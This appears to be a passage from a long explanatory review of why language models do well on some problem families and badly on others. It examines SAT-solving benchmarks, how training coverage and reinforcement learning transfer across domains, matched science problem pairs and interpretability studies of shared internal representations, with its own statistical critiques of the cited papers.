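Even so, wording clearly matters a great deal on this test. A loss of 20 to 30 points is much larger than what strong models lose on reworded school problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini kept rewriting each problem until other models failed, while ordinary rewording isn't designed to mislead.

### Two formulas that differ by one edit

In P2NPCBench, a computer runs the search. Zhang and colleagues instead asked 12 models, including GPT-5, o1 and Claude Opus 4, to decide for themselves whether formulas had a solution.

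They started with random 3-SAT formulas of 75 variables and found that most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. These models' accuracy was therefore nearly perfect at 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly every formula has a solution, and fell towards zero at five or more, where almost none does.

To get around this, Zhang and colleagues paired each formula that had no solution with a nearly identical one that did. They made the second by reversing, replacing or deleting a small part of the first. The five-clause formula at the start of this section can serve as half of such a pair. It has one solution, in which x is false and y and z are true. Changing its last clause from y ∨ ¬z to ¬y ∨ ¬z rules that solution out:

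$$(x\lor y)\land(\lnot x\lor z)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot z)\land(\lnot y\lor z)\land(\lnot y\lor\lnot z).$$

A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about the original and wrong about the edited version. Its accuracy over many such pairs is 50%. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave credit only when a model was right about both members. For M pairs, write A<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable formula in pair i and B<sub>i</sub> = 1 if it is right about the unsatisfiable one, with 0 otherwise. The paired score, which they call the accurate differentiation rate, is

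$$\text{ADR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}A_iB_i.$$

| Way of answering | Right on satisfiable formulas | Right on unsatisfiable formulas | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| right on all satisfiable formulas and 60% of the others | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

By this measure, models did well on very small formulas and got worse as the number of variables grew. At 25 variables, GPT-5 scored 79%, while most models that weren't built for reasoning scored below 20%. That is worse than random guessing, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer is hardly ever right about both formulas.

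At 50 variables GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. The 35% must be the score on finished runs alone, because if Zhang and colleagues had counted unfinished runs as wrong, the score could not have been much above 20%.

GPT-5 did much better on pairs of 2-SAT formulas than on pairs of 3-SAT formulas, and its paired score on 2-SAT was still high at 50 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely on 2-SAT pairs beyond ten variables. The comparison supports the idea that 3-SAT is harder for models, as it is for other solvers, but the 3-SAT formulas were probably also longer. Random 2-SAT formulas start to become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, while the 3-SAT pairs had between 3.5 and 4 clauses per variable. A 3-SAT formula with 50 variables would then contain several times as many symbols to keep track of as a 2-SAT formula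 with 50 variables.

#### The same formulas as networks and boxes

Any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other, so Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the formulas as two other problems, vertex cover and packing objects into a three-dimensional space. In vertex cover, the task is to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every connection touches at least one of them. Each translated problem has a solution exactly when the original formula does.

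Across all the models, the verdicts on a formula and its vertex-cover version matched 75.3% of the time, and those on a formula and its packing version matched 80.2% of the time. When the formula and vertex-cover verdicts differed, the formula verdict was right 73% of the time. For packing, the split was close to even, at 53% and 47%.

Zhang and colleagues see this agreement as a sign that models apply stable rules across representations. But a model that usually answers "yes" will often give matching answers even if its answers don't depend on the problem. If it answers "yes" 85% of the time to each version, and the two answers are otherwise unrelated, they will match about 75% of the time.

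GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables was 79% on the formulas but only about 27% on the vertex-cover versions, which is about what coin flips would give. However, the translation also makes the problem much bigger. The textbook method uses two connected points for each variable and a triangle for each clause, so a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses becomes a network with 320 points and 565 connections. The model has far more to keep track of, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar notation alone.

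### Formulas that are costly for a solver

Verma tested the view another way, by asking whether formulas that take an ordinary solver longer are also harder for a language model. Random formulas are a poor test of this, because the hardest ones also have a particular number of clauses per variable, and a model might respond to that number without reasoning. Verma needed formulas that looked similar but took very different amounts of work to solve.

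The formulas describe a network whose rules cannot all be satisfied. The network can be pictured as lamps joined by wires, where each wire is on or off and each lamp must have either an odd or an even number of its wires on. Adding up the wires that are on at every lamp always gives an even total, because each wire joins two lamps and is counted twice. If an odd number of lamps must have an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the rules contradict each other.

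When the network is shaped like a ladder, a solver can work from one end to the other and needs to store only a little information at each step. When the lamps are highly interconnected, forming an expander, there is no good place to divide the problem. Mathematicians have proved that the standard kind of step-by-step proof used by solvers must become exponentially longer as such a network grows. The formulas for both kinds of network have at most three parts per clause and nearly the same number of clauses per variable.

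At about 60 variables, Glucose ran into 51 times as many dead ends on the expanders as on the ladders. But Verma gave the language models formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy on larger ones was likely to be too low to compare. At 12 to 24 variables, the expanders were only about three and a half times as hard for Glucose as the ladders.

| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
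|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladder, cheaper for a solver | no solution | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| expander, costlier for a solver | no solution | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| random, many clauses | no solution | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| random, few clauses | has a solution | 92% | 100% | 38% |

The formulas that were hard for Glucose were not consistently hard for the models. If they had been, all three models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. On average, the models did only 1.7 points better on ladders. Among the formulas with no solution, the random ones took Glucose the least computation, yet two of the models almost never got them right.

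The scores on random formulas suggest that the models mostly weren't solving the problems. Llama 4 was right about every random formula that had a solution and wrong about every one that didn't, which is what happens when a model always answers "satisfiable". Its paired score on such formulas would be zero. Mistral Large 3 scored low partly because it gave no usable verdict on 29% of all the problems.

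Verma also measured how much working the models wrote. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, used a median of about 10,000 tokens on ladders and 8,400 on expanders, even though expanders take a solver more computation. With a larger token limit and harder formulas, it used slightly more on expanders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the first test, every run that gave a verdict on the random formulas with no solution reached the token limit. The token counts leave out runs that reached the limit, so they may miss the cases where difficulty had the most effect.

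#### Renaming the pigeons

Verma's last experiment used the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share one. A formula with a variable for each combination of pigeon and hole can state that every pigeon has a hole and that no two share one. This formula has no solution, and as with the expanders, ordinary solvers need very long step-by-step proofs to show it.

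Verma took five such formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the order of the text. These changes don't affect the logic or the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 was right about all five originals but only 7% of the new versions. Llama 4 was right about none of the originals and 7% of the new versions. Its small change in score isn't a sign of robustness, because it was wrong about nearly everything to begin with.

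Llama 3.3 had evidently learned to associate the usual arrangement of a pigeonhole formula with the answer "no solution". In another test that supports this, Verma gave it 48 formulas that looked like pigeonhole problems but had solutions. It wrongly rejected nine of these, whereas it rejected only one of 48 random formulas of the same size. The text-likelihood account explains these results better than computational difficulty does.

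### Writing a program and giving a verdict

These results conflict less than they seem, because the models were doing different tasks. To solve a problem in P2NPCBench, a model has to find a method that is always correct and fast enough to pass the tests. Problems in P have such methods, often in textbooks. No known method for an NP-complete problem is fast on every input, so the model has to combine a search with shortcuts. That takes more code, and a shortcut that works on small examples may fail on unusual ones. Models can therefore do worse on NP-complete problems without performing any of the search themselves.

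To say whether a formula has a solution, a model has to recognise the problem, search for a solution in its own working, or guess. Verma cites a 2025 proof that models of this type can in principle solve 3-SAT by writing out a search with backtracking, but the working gets very long as formulas grow. A model that guesses skips this working, so harder formulas don't lower its score.

The strength of the model therefore affects whether a problem's computational difficulty changes its performance. GPT-5 could tell most paired formulas apart at 25 variables. It did worse on larger formulas and better on 2-SAT than on 3-SAT, as the theory predicts. Verma's three main models were weaker and weren't reasoning models, and they often couldn't tell whether even a small formula had a solution. They also weren't tested on the formulas for which the amount of work the solver had to do differed by a factor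 of 51. A fairer test would give a strong reasoning model ladder and expander formulas with 60 variables and require it to justify its answers.

Even that test might not show a difference. Expanders are hard for Glucose because of the kind of proof it builds. Someone who notices that the rules are about odd and even numbers can add the rules together and refute a ladder or an expander in one line. ProofGrid's subset-cardinality problems have a similar shortcut, counting. How hard a problem is depends partly on which methods the solver can use, and a language model learns most of its methods in training.

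## The view that models do well where they were trained

The fourth explanation is uneven training. A model may do well in algebra and badly in topology because it was trained on many algebra problems and almost no topology problems.

### How training can favour a problem family

Pre-training text contains some kinds of problem far more often than others, and a model can learn a method only if it appears in that text. The early evidence that this matters was correlational. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues reported that models were better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training text, and a year later McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in sorting tests. But common tasks can differ from rare ones in other ways, so experiments that change the training are better evidence.

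Reinforcement learning adds a bias towards answers that a program can check. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 answers to each training problem and gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Their training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, and training makes the four right answers more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

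This kind of training needs an automatic way to check answers and a model that already succeeds occasionally. A family of problems that is common in pre-training text is more likely to produce those first successes, so the two biases can reinforce each other. Mathematics with a numerical answer and code with a set of tests are easy to check. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues had to use a small language model as the judge because the answers could be worded in many ways.

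### Karpathy's version

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the best-known case for this view. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that because developers can use this training in checkable domains, models "'spike' in capability in the vicinity of these domains". In a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quoted, he explained that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get a reward. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei likewise expects AI to be much smarter at tasks that are easy to check.

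Karpathy also says he has lost trust in benchmarks. Most of them have checkable answers too, so a laboratory can build training problems that closely resemble a benchmark and raise its model's score without making the model much better at anything else.

In April 2026, Karpathy added the laboratories' own priorities to the theory. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which may have improved at chess because its training data included much more of it. The summary, which he says an AI wrote from his talk and earlier posts, also includes a formula that multiplies checkability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula is too rough to use for calculation, and economic value presumably matters mainly because it attracts training attention.

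The theory fits many everyday failures. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, mentions models that are extremely good at code and mathematics but get confused about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. (The car has to get there too.)

The view can't be tested if "vicinity" is defined only after the results are known. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on mathematics, and its physics improves but its reading of tables doesn't. A proponent could then say that physics is near mathematics and tables are far from it, and could explain any other result the same way. The strictest version of the view can be tested, because it predicts that training will improve performance on the trained family of problems and little else.

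### Training on one domain and testing on others

Cheng and colleagues tested something close to this with Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which means predicting what a program does without running it. For each domain, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems, then did the same with the 32B version. They also trained on all 18,000 problems together.

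Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on another domain. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they were trained on them directly. The strict prediction that models improve only where they were trained therefore fails for the first three domains and roughly holds for the other three. Training on a mix of domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

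Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 was pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning of any kind could bring those abilities out. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of each domain was in the pre-training text. Their results also fit another explanation, that training in other domains helps more on easy tests. Such training raised scores much more on the easier mathematics tests than on AIME, and much more on easy coding tests than on hard ones. Scores barely rose on the tests where they started lowest.

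The contrast is greatest on Zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the doctor lives next to the red house" determine who lives where. A 7B model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. Three other models, built from the same Qwen model but trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 0.07%, 0.6% and 1.0%. Poor reasoning probably doesn't explain scores this low, because the test gives partial credit and a model that filled in the grid at random should usually earn some. The three models may have failed to give their answers in the required form, which the first model had learned from training on Guru.

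A month later, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) published a broader test of mathematical training, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement, with rewards for its own correct answers. The table gives their scores as percentages.

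| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning and one by imitation. The first improved on every kind of task tested, while the second got worse at coding and much worse at tasks such as answering questions in a conversation. The subjects covered in training can't alone explain this difference. Imitation also changed the model's choice of words far more, even on unrelated tasks, which may have damaged abilities it already had.

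The average gain outside mathematics is less impressive than it looks. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-trained model on science, coding, planning and medicine, but its four scores average 51.0. Two-thirds of the total gain comes from the planning test, where both training methods raised a near-zero score to between 65% and 69%. The similar jumps suggest that the model mostly learned how to give an answer. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points, which is still far more than the strict theory allows.

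*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports how a model trained to find counterexamples scored on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Its score rose from 13% before training to 55% after imitation and 65% after reinforcement learning. The initial score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the required template, which it learned to do during imitation. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore the better estimate of transfer.

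Newer work has found that training in one domain can help a second domain more than training in the second helps the first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, the language for querying databases. It calculates the minimum accuracy a model should have, with high probability, in each domain. Training in one domain raised the minimum in another in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics raised it in all three other domains, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training on SQL lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points, and training in other domains never brought the minimum for SQL above 13%. These minimums are guarantees rather than measured scores, and a small rise in one needn't mean an equal rise in accuracy.

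#### Whether the reward has to check the answer

If models are good at mathematics because of checkable rewards, other rewards should work much less well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests this by varying the training prompts and the kind of reward separately. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with checked answers. But on open-ended tasks, checked answers soon stopped helping, whatever the prompts, and further improvement needed the scoring model.

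This fits poorly with Karpathy's theory, at least for small models. The models improved at mathematics without mathematical prompts or an answer checker, presumably because pre-training had already taught them much of what they needed. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which random rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics, though such methods worked much less well in other model families.

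However, leading laboratories train far larger models for far longer. Almost any reward may be enough to produce the first gains, while later gains may need a reliable check. Experiments on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can't rule that out.

#### The same methods in different wording

The wording of the training problems matters as well as their subject. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, as everyday stories with the same underlying calculation. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on either the stories or the originals.

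The stories raised the model's average in mathematics from 64.2% to 69.0%, and its average on five general reasoning tests from 62.5% to 65.0%. The original contest problems raised the mathematics average by only about a point and lowered the coding average from 46.9% to 42.1%. Imitating solutions to the original problems lowered the mathematics average to 43.4%. Zhang and colleagues think that the contest format prompts models to recall stock programs instead of working through the problem.

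If that is right, a model can practise a method thousands of times and still tie it to one style of writing. Training coverage would then partly explain why models depend on surface form. But the scores for the original problems need checking, because the same figures appear in another table in the paper as the results of two competing methods.

### Algebra training and other branches of mathematics

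Comparing subjects within mathematics is a stricter test, because the kind of answer can stay the same. Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, sorted existing problems into algebra, geometry, analysis and topology, each with an easier and a harder level. They wanted to break mathematical ability into basic parts and see how training one affects the others.

Kuang and colleagues first tested 18 models. Most did better in algebra and analysis than in geometry and topology. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 93.6% on easier algebra and 52.9% on easier topology. Kuang and colleagues report that geometry and topology are rare in the open models' training data, but give no figures. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception to the pattern. It scored 82.7% on harder topology, slightly above its 80.9% on harder algebra, and did worst in analysis.

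They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by imitation, each on one field, and trained another copy only on completing mathematical definitions. Each cell of the table gives the percentage score on easier problems, then on harder ones.

| Extra training | Algebra | Analysis | Geometry | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80.5, 65.2 | 67.7, 66.5 | 57.3, 51.9 | 52.1, 53.4 |
| algebra | 80.2, 69.7 | 75.8, 71.5 | 65.7, 57.5 | 56.0, 62.3 |
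| analysis | 81.3, 66.4 | 71.8, 64.9 | 58.2, 55.8 | 46.1, 54.1 |
| geometry | 79.6, 68.1 | 69.8, 59.5 | 57.3, 56.0 | 52.8, 60.9 |
| topology | 79.7, 64.4 | 71.5, 59.2 | 61.7, 55.6 | 53.7, 59.1 |
| definitions | 81.3, 66.1 | 69.7, 72.3 | 62.3, 59.8 | 55.6, 57.2 |

Kuang and colleagues report that training on algebra improved the score on easier geometry by 13.6 points. That figure depends on a starting score of 52.1%, which seems to be topology's score copied into the geometry column. Their earlier test of the same model gives 57.3% for geometry, the figure in the table here, which reduces the gain to 8.4 points. With the same correction, training on geometry left the score on easier geometry unchanged.

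Algebra training beat training in the field itself in all six comparisons, which covered analysis, geometry and topology at two levels each. This result doesn't depend on the starting scores, and it is the opposite of what the strict theory predicts.

One likely reason is that the names of the fields say little about the work involved. Suppose a rectangle is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has a diagonal of 15 cm. If its width is x, Pythagoras' theorem gives

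$$x^2+(x+3)^2=15^2,\qquad x^2+3x-108=0,\qquad (x-9)(x+12)=0,$$

so the width is 9 cm. This is a geometry problem, but after the first equation everything is algebra. A model that gets better at solving quadratics will get better at "geometry" without learning anything about shapes.

But training on geometry or topology lowered scores on harder analysis problems by about seven points, and training on analysis lowered scores on easier topology problems by six. The scores have no error ranges, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

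Kuang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B. Algebra training again helped the other three fields, but only by 0.6 to 2.8 points. It is unclear whether algebra training helped geometry more than geometry training did, because the geometry and analysis columns seem to have been swapped between two of the paper's tables. As printed, geometry training was better for geometry by one or two points. With the columns switched, geometry training made geometry results slightly worse, and algebra training was clearly better.

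The study also covers three kinds of reasoning: completing definitions and properties, solving problems in formal mathematical language, and judging statements with the help of counterexamples. Training on definitions alone raised accuracy on the formal problems from 34.4% to 53.5%. Training on the formal problems raised it to 53.7%, and training on counterexamples to 50.3%. Kuang and colleagues conclude that understanding concepts supports more advanced reasoning. But the three kinds of training had nearly the same effect, so the cause may be something they share, such as practice at giving a final answer in the expected form.

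All three kinds of training probably add two or three points to the model's score on counterexamples. The gain appears to be about ten points because the paper starts from a score of 30.2, but elsewhere it gives 30.2 as the model's result on a different measure and 38.3 as its score on this one.

Training on formal problems also lowered the model's accuracy at naming the concept being defined, from 50.3% to 44.4%, and at completing properties, from 34.4% to 25.1%. Kuang and colleagues describe this as forgetting basic concepts because of too much emphasis on hard problems.

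### Science problems with matching steps

Training can supply both facts and methods, and a model's failure on a problem doesn't show which it lacked. In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to separate the two with 144 matched pairs of science problems. The problems in each pair are meant to have the same solution steps but need different knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a partner for each original problem, and it and two other language models judged the results.

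In one pair, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres. The chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration C of 0.10 and a dissociation constant K of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solutions are

$$P=\frac{nRT}{V}=\frac{2.0\times0.0821\times300}{49.2}\approx1.0\text{ atm},\qquad \text{pH}=-\log_{10}\sqrt{KC}\approx2.87.$$

Both require the solver to recall a formula, put in the numbers and calculate.

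The team compared a reasoning setting with a standard one in five cases. In two, they turned a single model's reasoning mode on and off, and in the other three, they compared a reasoning model with a separate standard model. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning setting solved a problem that the standard one had failed.

Across all five comparisons, 69 pairs showed at least one gain. In 63 of these (91.3%), only one of the two problems showed a gain. Abdaljalil and colleagues call these gains knowledge-dependent. They argue that better reasoning would help with both problems, since the steps are the same, and conclude that the models mostly became better at retrieving facts.

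But gains would be mostly one-sided even if they fell at random. Suppose each problem has an independent chance g of showing a gain. A pair then has a one-sided gain with probability 2g(1 − g) and any gain with probability 1 − (1 − g)², so the one-sided share is

$$\frac{2g(1-g)}{1-(1-g)^2}=\frac{2(1-g)}{2-g}.$$

At g = 0.05 this is about 97%. Rare events seldom strike twice in the same pair, whatever causes them.

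The table makes the same calculation for each comparison, taking g from the number of problems that showed a gain out of 288.

| Comparison | Pairs with one gain | Pairs with two gains | One-sided share | One-sided share by chance | Pairs with two gains by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 17 | 2 | 89.5% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
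| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 77.8% | 96.0% | 0.8 |
| All five | 63 | 6 | 91.3% | 96.9% | 2.3 |

Six pairs had gains on both problems. Chance alone would produce about 2.3 such pairs on average, and six or more only about 3% of the time. This is slight evidence that the two problems in a pair tend to improve together, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. But it isn't good evidence of better reasoning, because four of the six pairs come from one comparison between two different models, and paired problems can share a format or a level of difficulty as well as their steps.

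The two comparisons of reasoning on and off showed no overall improvement. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had failed with reasoning off, and failed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. The problems in 103 of the 144 pairs are multiple choice with four options, so a lucky guess can easily look like a gain.

The o3-mini comparison has a different flaw. The model solved 16 problems that GPT-4o-mini missed, but missed 87 that GPT-4o-mini solved. It also scored 65.1% on graduate-level physics in GPQA but only 43.6% on easier physics in MMLU-STEM. It seems more likely that its answers were misread than that it knows graduate-level physics better than easier physics.

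Some pairs also don't match as intended. The pH problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. Another pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, and the answer key gives 0.6247 for both versions. That is correct for the physics version, about oxygen intake. But the range in the chemistry version, about salt solutions, runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above, which gives about 0.878. A model that solved both correctly would get credit for only one. Both versions also rely on the same statistical theorem, so they don't separate different kinds of knowledge.

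The 91.3% therefore shows only that two-sided gains were rare. To learn anything about knowledge, the team would have to compare how many occurred with how many would be expected by chance, in a setting where reasoning mode clearly helps. Supplying the formulas would test this more directly.

### Missing knowledge, missing methods and unused methods

The division into knowledge and reasoning also leaves out a common failure, in which a model knows the right method but doesn't use it. A model might get the pH problem wrong because it doesn't know that pH is minus the logarithm of the hydrogen-ion concentration, or because it knows this but has no method for finding the concentration in a weak acid. It might also know both and still treat the acid as strong, which gives a pH of 1.

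Each failure needs a different test. Stating the definition of pH helps only a model that lacked or couldn't recall it. A worked example with another weak acid supplies the method. If the model sometimes solves the original problem without help, it already has the definition and the method but doesn't use them reliably.

Repeated attempts can therefore help show what training has changed. Cheng and colleagues compared their 7B model with the original Qwen model on AIME problems. The trained model did better with a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64 attempts. Much of the training had evidently made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. On Zebra puzzles, the trained model stayed ahead, which suggests that it had learned something new, whether a method or just the answer format. Cheng and colleagues add that how much a model gains from more attempts depends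 on how much randomness the tester allows.

Rewording a problem can also show that a model has a method it wasn't using. Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model their contest problems in several forms. It solved 23.8% in the original form and 42.2% as stories. On the originals, it tried to write code 39% of the time and was right in only 18.4% of those cases. Writing code explains little of the gap, though, because the model solved only 27.2% of the originals when it didn't write code. The rest may come from clearer wording or easier numbers in the stories.

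If a model already has the needed methods but doesn't use them, almost any reinforcement learning may bring them out, which would explain why training on chat prompts improved mathematics. If the model lacks the methods, it has to train on something that contains them. A direct test would pre-train two models identically, except that only one would see problems from a rare family, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. None of these experiments did that, since they all started from models whose pre-training was already finished.

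## Whether models represent the same problem alike inside

A digital logic circuit passes on-or-off inputs through gates such as AND and OR. In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence Expanding*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 questions about how many outputs of a small circuit would change if one input flipped, and presented each question in 15 notations. Qwen3-32B got 100% right when the circuits were written as Boolean expressions, 89% in ordinary English and 12.5% in a notation called a signal propagation trace.

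Such a gap could have two causes. The model may turn every notation into the same internal description of the circuit, but make mistakes while reading the notation or carrying out the steps. If so, reading the notations better would help it do as well on its weak ones as on its strong ones. Or it may use separate procedures for Boolean expressions and signal traces, in which case practice with expressions might not help with traces.

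Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Yang and colleagues also measured how Qwen's attention moved over the text, in two ways meant to show how well each notation activates and organises the model's knowledge. A "partial truth table" scored higher than English on both measures, although Qwen answered only 21% of questions correctly in that notation. The partial table may leave out information that the other notations include. Other researchers have examined and altered the model's internal workings more directly.

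### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from that list. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to recover a fact from the activations, such as which month a sentence mentions. If it works on new sentences, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect that a problem is in capital letters even if capitals never affect the answer.

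Researchers test what information a model uses by changing its activations and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. They can copy activations from one problem into another (patching), delete some of them (ablation) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If copying a few activations from "6 + 8 =" into "2 + 3 =" makes the model answer 14, those activations must carry the sum in a form that later layers can use.

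### Ten directions shared by prose, mathematics and code

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a representation shared by very different kinds of text. They took 18 reasoning concepts, such as putting things in order and finding a greatest common divisor, and wrote three examples of each in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. One concept is modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" give "Q". The English example is an inference from rain to wet ground. The mathematical version is P → Q, P ⊢ Q, and the Python version is a function that returns q if p is true.

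In all five models Yuan and Su tested, which had between 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, the form of a text affected the activations far more than its concept did. To separate the two, they averaged the activations for all 18 texts about each concept, which cancels much of what is peculiar to one form. They then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most, where each direction is a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the list. Probes trained to identify the concept in one form and tested on another were right 33% to 60% of the time with the full activations and 53% to 72% with only the ten directions, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

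Next came the intervention. To patch prose into mathematics, Yuan and Su changed the activations h at the last token of the mathematical text to

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{maths}}+P\,(h_{\text{prose}}-h_{\text{maths}}),$$

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the ten directions. They then counted how many of the model's ten likeliest next tokens stayed the same.

| What they replaced | Likeliest next tokens that stayed the same |
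|---|---|
| ten random directions | about 99% |
| the ten shared directions | 90–96% |
| the ten directions in which activations vary most | 60–74% |
| all the activations | 44–56% |

The result supports a weaker claim than Yuan and Su's conclusion that the ten directions are enough to carry reasoning from one form to another. Interventions that change nothing score best, so leaving the model alone would score 100%, and random directions came closest to that. As Yuan and Su reply, the shared directions do matter, since deleting them changes the model's predictions. But deleting five directions associated with form changed the predictions more in all five models, and at least ten times as much in four of them.

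Every published score also lies above its own 95% confidence interval. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score is 94% and the interval is 89% to 92%. The scores may come from each model's best layer and the intervals from several layers.

A more convincing test would copy the ten directions from a different concept and check whether the model's predictions changed to match. It would also use unfinished problems, because Yuan and Su's texts included the conclusion, so the model didn't have to do any reasoning to predict what came next.

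#### The gap between mathematics and code

When Yuan and Su replaced all the activations, patching English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the most likely next tokens, while patching English into code preserved 16% to 22%. In every model, the share preserved was three to just over four times as high for mathematics as for code. They suggest that models represent statements of what is true, as in prose and mathematics, differently from lists of operations to perform, as in code.

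Their own results for Chinese count against this. Patching activations from English prose into Chinese prose preserved only 27% to 50%, although both state the same facts in sentences. The score may instead depend on what usually follows each kind of text. A line of Python is probably followed by a line break or more code, whatever the concept, and activations from an English sentence would disturb that prediction.

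### Parts that recognise a concept and parts that produce the answer

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) directly tested whether the parts of a model that represent a concept similarly across formats also produce the model's answers. They tested four models with up to 72 billion parameters on seven simple relations, such as opposites and plurals. The prompts gave a few worked examples in English, in another language or as multiple-choice questions.

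They ranked attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, in two ways. The first ranking was by how much copying a head's activations into a prompt with scrambled examples raised the chance of the right answer. The second was by how similar a head's activations were for the same relation in different formats. The top 50 heads in the two rankings had one head in common in Llama 3.1 70B and three in Qwen2.5 72B.

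In a steering experiment, Opiełka and colleagues compared the attention heads that drive Llama 3.1 70B's answers with those that represent a relation alike across prompt formats. They gave the model a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". They then added activations from one set of heads or the other, taken from prompts about opposites. With the heads that drive answers, activations from English prompts raised the chance of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but those from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and those from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket. With the heads that represent the relation alike across formats, the chance of "sweet" rose by 49 points using activations from English prompts, 54 using French and 35 using multiple-choice.

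The model contains a representation of "opposite" that is largely independent of format and can affect the answer. But adding this representation had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of opposites. The model normally seems to start the task using parts that mix the relation with the format.

Format doesn't always matter this much. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it, for tasks such as naming a country's capital. On average, 73% of the attention heads it identified for a task were the same for both kinds of prompt.

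### How models add 36 and 59

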